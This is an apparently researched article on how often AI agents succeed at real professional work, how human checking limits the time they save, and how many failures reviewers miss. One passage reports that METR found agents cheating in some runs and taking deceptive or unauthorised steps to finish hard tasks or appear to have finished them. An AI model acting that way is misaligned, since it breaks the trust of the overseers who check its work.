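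Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. They could also do many more steps in a single turn: GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. This is encouraging because most current agents use such models. But adding numbers is much simpler than office work, where an agent also has to decide what to do next and may not recognise a mistake. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was only about 2 hours 17 minutes.

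### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much checks between steps can achieve under ideal conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks.

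Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves. A fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned only the next move and the resulting position. The system collected several answers for each move and accepted one as soon as it led every other answer by three votes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of *k* votes gives the right result with probability:

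$$P = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If each move relies on a single answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a chain is more likely than not to contain a mistake after about 700 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, which gives a chain of a million moves a 99.9% chance of containing no mistakes. In the actual run, every move was correct.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. In the full puzzle, however, some moves were much more error-prone than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Wrong answers often came with long, confused reasoning or a faulty format, so the system discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

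The approach also depends on the steps being easy. At *p* = 0.5 the formula gives 50% however large the required lead, and at lower values of *p* voting makes the result worse. If the wrong answers are scattered over many alternatives, the right one can still win with less than half the votes. But when failures tend to agree, a company could not make an agent reliable by voting on whole tasks that it fails half the time. It would first have to divide the work into steps the agent usually gets right. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy in advance, and they leave open how a system might find a good division itself.

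Hiding earlier steps from the model also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) studies error recovery on the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces have to change places. In one of its baseline methods, the model is given only the current position at each step, so the text of earlier mistakes cannot mislead it. But if an incorrect position is passed on, the next call includes no history that could reveal the error.

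Votes are also easy to count in a puzzle, where two correct answers are identical. Two good market reports will differ in almost every sentence, so a person or another program has to judge whether they agree, and that judgement can be wrong too.

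## How often do agents fail on real professional work?

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete the jobs their own employees give them. These jobs are much closer to ordinary work than puzzles or benchmark tasks. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks with no human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A researcher who gives an agent a three-hour job should therefore expect to step in or get a bad result slightly more than half the time.

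The rate also varies widely with the kind of work. The table gives OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October. Some appeared in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A training run is the long computation in which a model learns. Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model for users.

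| Kind of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

In the upper half of the table, the agent mostly reads something and reports on it, while in the lower half it builds or starts something that other people will rely on. Some kinds of work probably also involve longer tasks, which would explain part of the spread in success rates, from 25% to 79%. A team that gave its agents equal numbers of all eight kinds of job would see a 51% success rate, and could cut its failures considerably just by changing which jobs it delegates.

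The high rate on technical questions has some independent support. In September, OpenAI reported that attendance had fallen at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them.

Agents with these failure rates can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The question was hypothetical, but the researchers also use agents heavily. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. These users are experts who can direct an agent and recognise a bad result, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how well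 the same agents would work unattended.

### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI explained its method on 6 September in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, to decide whether each session had achieved what the researcher asked for. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and included only those whose outcome it could determine. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so some of these details may not apply there.

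Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier labels 70 of 100 tasks as successes or failures, and 46% of those are successes. Depending on the other 30, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Tasks whose outcome is hard to establish are probably also harder to do, so the published rate is probably too high. An AI judge may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar reports that assignments at OpenAI that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

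On the other hand, a task doesn't count towards the 46% if a person intervened, even if the agent only needed a hint and then did the job well. In September, OpenAI wrote that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that held in March, when 13% of such tasks succeeded unaided, more than 26% succeeded with or without help. So the remaining 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October must include some that an agent did well with help. For someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, these still count as failures, because nobody would have been there to help.

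The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed between March and October. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if the researchers moved on to harder jobs as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves. Either way, the rate applies to jobs that experienced users thought worth giving to an agent, which included very little high-level planning, at least up to August. A company that delegated everything on its task list would probably see a lower success rate.

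### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used both companies' data to estimate that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long, and OpenAI's on tasks about 16 minutes long. The OpenAI figure is already higher than the company's own data imply, because Naam adjusted it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

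Benchmarks suggest much longer times. On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is four hours. To extend the chart to newer models, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and a rule of thumb that five extra points on the index double the 80% horizon. This gives horizons of about nine hours, 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI, and about six hours, 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about both what agents can do now and how fast they will improve.

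We can use OpenAI's own figures for a rough check. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two success rates, assuming that a typical task's length is the geometric mean of its band's limits, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
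| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October curve reaches 80% at 16 minutes, matching Naam's figure. The exact match is partly luck, because he adjusted the data and the curve has to extend far below two hours to reach 80%, but it suggests his estimate is reasonable. The implied 50% horizon is more reliable because it lies close to the measured tasks. It is a little over two hours, about one eighteenth of the working week that press reports give for the best models on METR's latest tests.

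Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The implied 80% horizon barely changed. This fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, although a curve through two points is weak evidence. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with short routine jobs.

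### Why benchmarks give longer horizons

Part of the gap comes from how each side measures human time, since OpenAI's researchers already know the project and METR's professionals do not. The upper estimate Naam cites is that this familiarity makes the researchers ten times faster, which would shrink the gaps of 33 and 41 to 3.3 and 4.1. Naam is right that familiarity does not explain the whole gap, and the unexplained part is probably larger than those figures because ten is the upper estimate.

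But his multiples depend on the conversion from index points to hours. If we instead compare OpenAI's 16 minutes with the four hours on METR's chart, the gap is 15-fold, and familiarity could explain most of it. That comparison understates the gap, because Claude Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Benchmark designers need clear instructions and results that a program can verify, so they tend to leave out unclear or open-ended jobs. A real request may omit something the researcher takes for granted, or depend on a change another team made last week. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and Naam credits it with working to improve its benchmarks in this respect.

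Training probably widens the gap further. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. It is much harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction. So a test that a program can score probably covers the kind of work that agents have practised most.

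### Work that needs judgment

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. These projects include making a program faster, finding security holes and rebuilding existing software. In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original source code. This is a lot of work, but success is easy to define because the two programs should behave alike. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do.

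In their November update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many designs by human colleagues the same researchers would reject, since most people's first ideas for a new test aren't very good either. The second result seems more informative because it includes a human comparison, but it concerns a narrow skill. Sayash Kapoor, who helped lead the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

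OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour, in which people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and models helped to carry them out. But one specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said that an agent had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, which are the skills a person needs to check an agent's work.

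### Automatic and expert scoring

A scoring program can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular collection of programming tasks. Human annotators and agents under human supervision inspected the tasks, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of them are broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, an agent with a score of 50% would be solving 71% of the valid tasks. If some broken tasks accepted wrong solutions, the agent's score would include work that had failed.

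Even a test without mistakes covers only part of what a professional wants. It can confirm that a new function returns the right values, but the maintainers who decide which changes go into a software project also want code that is documented, that other people can read and extend, and that has no side effects on features the tests don't cover. Code can pass every test and still need another hour of work before anyone would accept it. This helps explain why agents' success rates drop substantially when METR judges a result as a whole.

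Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work. METR found that they had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. On hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Human review of automatically scored runs is therefore most necessary on the tasks where it takes longest.

### What clients and professionals would accept

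Agents succeed least often when they have to deliver a whole project that a client would pay for. *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests this, the Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its projects come from freelance platforms such as Upwork and cover 23 sectors, including video editing, architecture, data analysis, jewellery design and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a human professional's and decide whether a client would pay for it.

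When the index started in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the CoWork application, succeeded on 4.17%, or one in 24. On METR's software tasks, the same model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The June score predates GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may do better.

Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research lead at Scale AI who contributed to the index, says agents can complete parts of these projects but cannot reliably complete the whole. Her example is a window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions, so nobody would pay for it. Requiring the whole project to be usable can produce a very low success rate even when most of the work is good. If each project has 30 requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 30 in only about 4% of projects.

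Evaluators did sometimes prefer an agent's logo to the human one, which Sehwag attributes partly to the subjectivity of such work. She also emphasises how little the top score has moved. It rose by two thirds in about half a year, but it started so low that agents still failed on 96% of projects.

Agents did better in a July 2026 test from the University of California, Berkeley, that used assignments from working professionals. The leading systems completed about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Yiyou Sun, one of the test's main creators, said the group built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Agents were far from that in July 2026, although more than a year of the predicted period remained. Agents do better still on personal chores such as handling email and bills, where the leading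 models failed just over a third of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

### Why the rates differ so much

The same generation of agents can succeed 79% of the time in one setting and less than 5% in another, partly because the jobs differ in size. OpenAI's researchers can divide a project and give an agent only the pieces that suit it, whereas in the Remote Labor Index the agent receives the whole commission, and one bad piece can spoil it.

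Results also depend on the field. The index deliberately covers many trades, and much of its work is visual. In METR's 2025 tests, agents' time horizons were far shorter for visual computer use than for software. An agent may write a good program for processing customer data but fail to notice that two objects overlap in a drawing. OpenAI's figures come from a company whose staff work mainly with code and text, where agents are strongest.

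The tests also define success differently. The Remote Labor Index requires work a client would buy, while OpenAI's September method used an AI classifier to judge success. In GDPval, another OpenAI test, experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and they can prefer one even if they think neither is fit to send out. If an evaluator accepted work that needed ten minutes of repair, many results that now count as failures would count as successes.

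An employer's own records are therefore a better guide than any of these published rates, if they include the jobs an employee had to rescue halfway through.

### How often do people fail at the same tasks?

A failure rate of 50% would be less worrying if people failed at the same tasks just as often. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure how often people fail, because it compares each agent's result with finished human work and leaves out freelancers who never delivered any. METR's data is more useful here because it includes failed human attempts as well as successful ones. Ord's analysis showed that most human attempts at 12-hour tasks failed, so a "12-hour task" is one that takes 12 hours for the minority who finish it.

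According to curves fitted to METR's data, GPT-5 was more reliable than the human participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5 was more reliable than they were on tasks of almost any length.

The participants, however, probably didn't try as hard as they would have in a job. METR has played down the human success rates because it thinks these people didn't have enough incentive to succeed. Someone paid to attempt an unfamiliar task may reasonably give up after several frustrating hours, whereas an employee with a deadline usually has to keep going. The comparison is extremely sensitive to motivation. If well-motivated people succeeded about twice as often on METR's longest tasks as these participants did, Claude Opus 4.5 would be more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes.

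Even with better incentives, METR's participants would differ from an employer's own staff, who know the project and can ask a colleague for help. An employee who gets stuck can also say so or ask for more time, and a late result is often less harmful than a wrong one. Some tasks, though, are impossible for anyone. If 10% of the two-to-four-hour requests at OpenAI had no solution, the agents' 46% success rate would mean they completed 51% of the tasks that could be done.

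An employer could make a fairer comparison by giving the same sample of jobs to an agent and to the people who normally do them, with the usual deadlines. A reviewer who doesn't know who produced each result would then score them all by the same standard.

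## How much checking does an agent that fails half the time need?

Someone has to find out which of an agent's results are good, and that can take more time than the agent saves. Suppose a professional gives a job to an agent, checks the result and, if it is wrong, does the job by hand. Let *S* be the time it takes to write the instructions, *R* the time to check the result, *H* the time to do the job by hand, and *p* the agent's success rate. The professional always spends *S* and *R*, and spends *H* as well whenever the agent fails. The expected human time per job is therefore:

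$$T = S + R + (1-p)H$$

The agent saves time only if *T* is less than *H*, which simplifies to:

$$S + R < pH$$

At a 50% success rate, delegating saves time only if instructing the agent and checking its work together take less than half as long as doing the job. Suppose a four-hour job needs 15 minutes of instruction and 45 minutes of checking. The professional spends one hour if the agent succeeds and five if it fails and they have to do the job themselves. The expected time is three hours, which saves one hour.

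Dividing *S* + *R* by *H* gives the success rate at which the agent breaks even. In this example it is 25%, so an agent that fails three times in four would add no time. If a three-hour research task at OpenAI also needed an hour of instruction and checking, the break-even rate would be 33%. At OpenAI's success rates of 23% in March and 46% in October, using the agent would have added about 19 minutes per task in March and saved about 23 minutes in October.

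Agents succeed more often on shorter tasks, but delegating these tasks doesn't always save a larger share of the human time, because even a short job needs instructions. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and the slope of 0.6 used earlier, instructions take 15 minutes for any job, and checking takes 45 minutes for every four hours of work. The agent then saves 25% of the human time on four-hour jobs and 29% on two-hour jobs, but only 9% on half-hour jobs. It also saves only 10% on 16-hour jobs, because it fails most of them.

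The formula assumes that the professional can do something else while the agent works and, optimistically, that the check catches every failure. It also treats a failed result as worthless. If the professional could repair a failed draft in two hours, the expected time for the four-hour job would fall from three hours to two. If the agent damaged files that someone had to restore, the expected time could exceed three hours.

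### When a second attempt is worth it

After a failure, the professional can also have the agent try again. In the four-hour example, a second attempt with new instructions takes another hour. If it succeeds half the time, it saves 2 hours of manual work on average, and the expected total falls from 3 hours to 2 hours 30 minutes.

If the second attempt succeeds only 1 time in 6, as it roughly would for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, it saves 40 minutes on average, and the expected total rises to 3 hours 10 minutes. Reusing the old instructions doesn't help enough, because the 45-minute check alone takes longer than the time the retry is expected to save. A second attempt makes more sense when the professional has found out from the check what went wrong, for example that the agent used last year's price list, and can correct it in a sentence.

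### GDPval

OpenAI has measured most of these quantities on expert work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished human result. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' results with the human ones without being told which was which, although they may sometimes have recognized the models' style.

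The professionals estimated that a task in this subset took them 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. An expert took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a result, so checking took 27% as long as doing the work.

Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how much faster an expert would be with a model's help. They used the formula above, but included the model's working time and left out the time to write instructions. They counted a result as a success only if the expert preferred it to the human one. In the table, a value below 1 means the model makes the expert slower.

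| Model | Success rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with one attempt, then redo by hand | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts, but the experts were only 1.12 times faster with it than without it once they had checked its results and redone the failures. GPT-5 was also 474 times cheaper before counting checks and rework, but only 1.18 times cheaper when experts checked a single attempt and redid the failures. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the test, put the advantage at roughly 100 times in both speed and cost, but noted that this excluded human oversight. A faster model would save little more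 time, because GPT-5 needed only about four and a half minutes per task.

The 1.12-fold speed-up saves 44 minutes per task, so it would disappear if the expert needed longer than that to write the request. A shorter request takes less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

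The 1.39-fold speed-up from repeated attempts is probably too high, because the calculation gives every retry the same chance of success as the first attempt. A retry with a 1 in 6 chance of success would save about 67 minutes of expert work on average but take 109 minutes to check. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the calculation underestimates the speed-up, because an expert would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at checking. Both effects are plausible, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

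The calculation also counts a usable result as a failure if it was weaker than the human one. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, they most often judged a result acceptable but weaker than the human one, and they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If that sample was typical, no more than 18% of all GPT-5's results were unfit for use. An employer who accepted the rest would need about three hours of expert time per task instead of almost seven. However, about 3% of the losing results were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, and the calculation doesn't include the harm such mistakes would cause.

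The 109-minute estimate for checking is also uncertain. The experts read at least two results, which takes longer than reading one, but they could use the human result to spot what the model had missed. An employer checking an agent's work has no finished version to compare it with. Many employers would also have a second person check a human professional's work. If that check took another 109 minutes, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

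The best newer model on a later *GDPval* conference poster matched or beat the human result in roughly 74% of comparisons, up from 47.6% for the best model in the original test. If checking took as long as before and the model worked as fast as GPT-5, the speed-up would rise from 1.24 to 1.85. Both speed-ups count ties as successes, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

If experts still had to spend 109 minutes checking every result, even a model that never failed would make them only about 3.6 times faster. So once an agent succeeds most of the time, shortening the checks matters more than raising the success rate further.

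### Some work is much cheaper to check

The time a check takes can depend on the agent's answer as well as on the task. Suppose an agent searches 200 paid invoices for a duplicate. If it reports a pair, an accountant can open both invoices and confirm the mistake within minutes, but if it reports no duplicates, the accountant can only confirm this by searching all 200.

The table shows how much this matters for a four-hour job with 15 minutes of instruction.

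| Time to check | Expected human time at 50% success | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 h 20 min | 8% |
| 45 minutes | 3 h | 25% |
| 1 h 45 min | 4 h | 50% |
| 3 h | 5 h 15 min | 81% |
| 4 h | 6 h 15 min | cannot break even |

An agent that fails nine times in ten still saves a little time if each check takes five minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the work, even an agent that never fails can't save time unless the employer stops checking some of its results.

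Programming and mathematics are often easy to check, but research is among the hardest work to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to tackle the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

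The research team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, mostly to understand why the agents had failed. An employer deciding whether to accept a result could skip that work. But the reviewers had also spent months on the same questions. A manager who had asked an agent to investigate something new would lack that knowledge, and would probably take longer to judge the result or judge it less reliably. The two rejections are also limited evidence of how good the work was, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

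Even experts with plenty of time don't always agree. In *GDPval*, two experts comparing the same results agreed 71% of the time, so if one expert checks this kind of work, another qualified person might disagree with their judgment.

### Why more agents do not produce more usable work

An employer can start as many agents as it can pay for, but the number of people who can judge their work grows much more slowly. Suppose one person can spend six hours a day checking results, at 45 minutes each. That is enough for eight results, and if the agent succeeds half the time, four of them will be good. If *C* is the checking time available per day, the number of good results that pass a check is:

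$$G = \frac{pC}{R}$$

The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula. Once there are enough results to keep the checker busy, more runs only add unchecked results. If agents produce 40 results a day and the checker reviews 8, the other 32 go unchecked, and about 16 of those are bad.

| Situation | Results checked per day | Good results among them | Results left unchecked | Bad results among the unchecked |
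|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 runs, 50% success | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 runs, 50% success | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 40 runs, 75% success | 8 | 6 | 32 | 8 |
| 40 runs, 50% success, checks take half as long | 16 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 40 runs, 50% success, two people checking | 16 | 8 | 24 | 12 |

From a 50% success rate, better agents can at most double the number of good checked results, because the checker can still review only eight results. Making checks quicker has no such limit. But the success rate can be easy to improve. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 general instructions to look over its files before submitting them, along with better tools and a way of choosing the best of four attempts. The instructions raised its success rate by 5 percentage points, which is worth about 20 minutes of expert time per GDPval task.

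Extra runs help a little if some failures are obvious. Suppose a five-minute glance can reject half of the failed results, and all other results still need the full 45 minutes. The checker could then check about nine results a day and find between four and five good ones. That uses one more run than before, not 32.

If the other 32 results wait in a queue, 160 build up in five days, which is four working weeks of checking. If the employer releases the 32 unchecked along with the four good ones, 16 of the 36 released results are bad, or 44%, compared with 50% if nobody had checked anything. The checker could instead look at all 40 for nine minutes each, but would probably miss more failures.

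Writing 40 sets of instructions at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, so one person could hardly create this backlog by hand. It is more likely to arise when a single standing instruction starts many runs, such as one for every customer request, or when agents hand tasks to other agents.

During peaks in use, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents working at once, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), and more than 10% had at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At October's rate of about 46 agent hours per researcher per day, a researcher who spent six hours a day only on checking would have about eight minutes for each hour of agent work.

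Some of that work, such as watching a training run, produces little to check. But Infobae reports that the researchers told OpenAI agents also produce "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. Cost doesn't seem to limit the researchers' use of agents, since the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September.

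### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies are a good place to look for this bottleneck because they record who reviews what. Programmers change shared code by submitting a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

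They reached the target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. He and his colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI tools with their coworkers' output in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI use alone multiplied output by about 1.5.

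The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

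Since the total more than tripled, these percentages imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to what the formula for checking capacity predicts. Each reviewer did about as much careful checking as before, and the additional pull requests received only an approval without comment or an automated review.

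The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, which may take longer with fewer people reading the code.

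The results also don't show what would happen if a company let through the raw output of an agent that fails half the time. Developers choose what to submit, and presumably discard or repair many bad results first. Even at the end of the study, 85% of pull requests went into the product. Unusually, the company also set no limit on what its developers spent on AI tools, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

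Public software projects show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less detailed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use, and this rate hardly changed over time. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. It fell below 30% for contributors the study calls fleet operators.

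The 8-point gap disappeared when contributors were weighted, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The fleet operators' review rate was already relatively low, about 50%, in early 2024, before agents became common, so AI explains only part of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little previous involvement in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers' contributions usually took longer without AI.

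### Isn't a coin flip useless?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability at all. Still, an agent that succeeds half the time produces finished work that would have taken a person hours, and nobody could produce a correct financial model or a working program by chance. People often go further than Marcus and compare such an agent to a coin flip, but a coin only chooses between two answers that someone already has.

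The comparison also leaves out the option of discarding failures. Suppose a company has a long list of useful but optional improvements to its software, and drops any that the agent gets wrong. The human time for each good result is then (*S* + *R*)/*p*. If instruction and checking take an hour per attempt and the agent succeeds 50% of the time, each good result takes two hours of human time instead of four. A reader commenting under Marcus's post argued that the success rate can be very valuable where someone reviews the results and keeps the good ones, but is a disaster where they go straight to a customer.

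OpenAI's researchers seem to find the first kind of use worthwhile. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. But the researchers are experts in the work they delegate. Marcus's objection is right for someone who cannot tell a good result from a bad one, or who would take almost as long to check the work as to do it.

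### Fewer failures can each take more work

In his note for METR, Kwa doubts that an agent that fails half as often will need half as much human attention. He reasons that a better agent will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

In the four-hour example, raising the success rate from 50% to 75% should cut the expected human time from three hours to two if checking still takes 45 minutes. If the remaining mistakes are subtler and take 1 hour 45 minutes to find, the expected time is three hours again, because the checker doesn't know in advance which results are wrong and has to give every result the longer check.

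If the professional can always discard the agent's result and start again, which takes four hours in this example, correcting a failure never has to take longer than that. Starting again may not be possible when the agent works inside a large existing project, because other people may already have built on its mistake.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than other pull requests to go from first human review to completion, after adjusting for size, author and month. They received slightly more comments but didn't go through more rounds of correction. This is consistent with AI-written work taking more effort to judge, but the changes may also have been more complex in ways the data did not capture.

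To find out how much time an agent saves, Kwa suggests using screen recordings or the logs of programming tools to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves. An employer could start by timing a few dozen jobs, recording the checks on good and bad results separately and including the time people lose when they stop their own work to deal with a failure.

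## How many failures get past the person checking?

The time calculations above assumed that a professional who checks an agent's work catches every failure. Real reviewers miss some, so part of the work they accept is bad. Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *d* the detection rate, the share of failed results that the check catches. If the reviewer never rejects a good result, the accepted work consists of all the good results, *p*, plus the failures the reviewer missed, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The share of accepted results that are bad is therefore:

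$$b = \frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose an agent produces 100 results and half of them are bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of the failures rejects 40 results and accepts the other 60, 10 of which (17%) are bad. The table shows the share of accepted results that are bad for other combinations.

| Detection rate | Bad share at 50% success | Bad share at 75% success | Bad share at 90% success |
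|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 17% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If an employer wants at most 1% of accepted work to be bad, the reviewer has to catch 99% of failures when the agent succeeds half the time, and 91% when it succeeds nine times in ten. Rejecting good work slightly raises the share of accepted work that is bad. When the agent succeeds half the time and a reviewer catches 80% of failures, that share is 17% if the reviewer accepts all the good work and 18% if the reviewer rejects one good result in ten.

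### Measured detection rates

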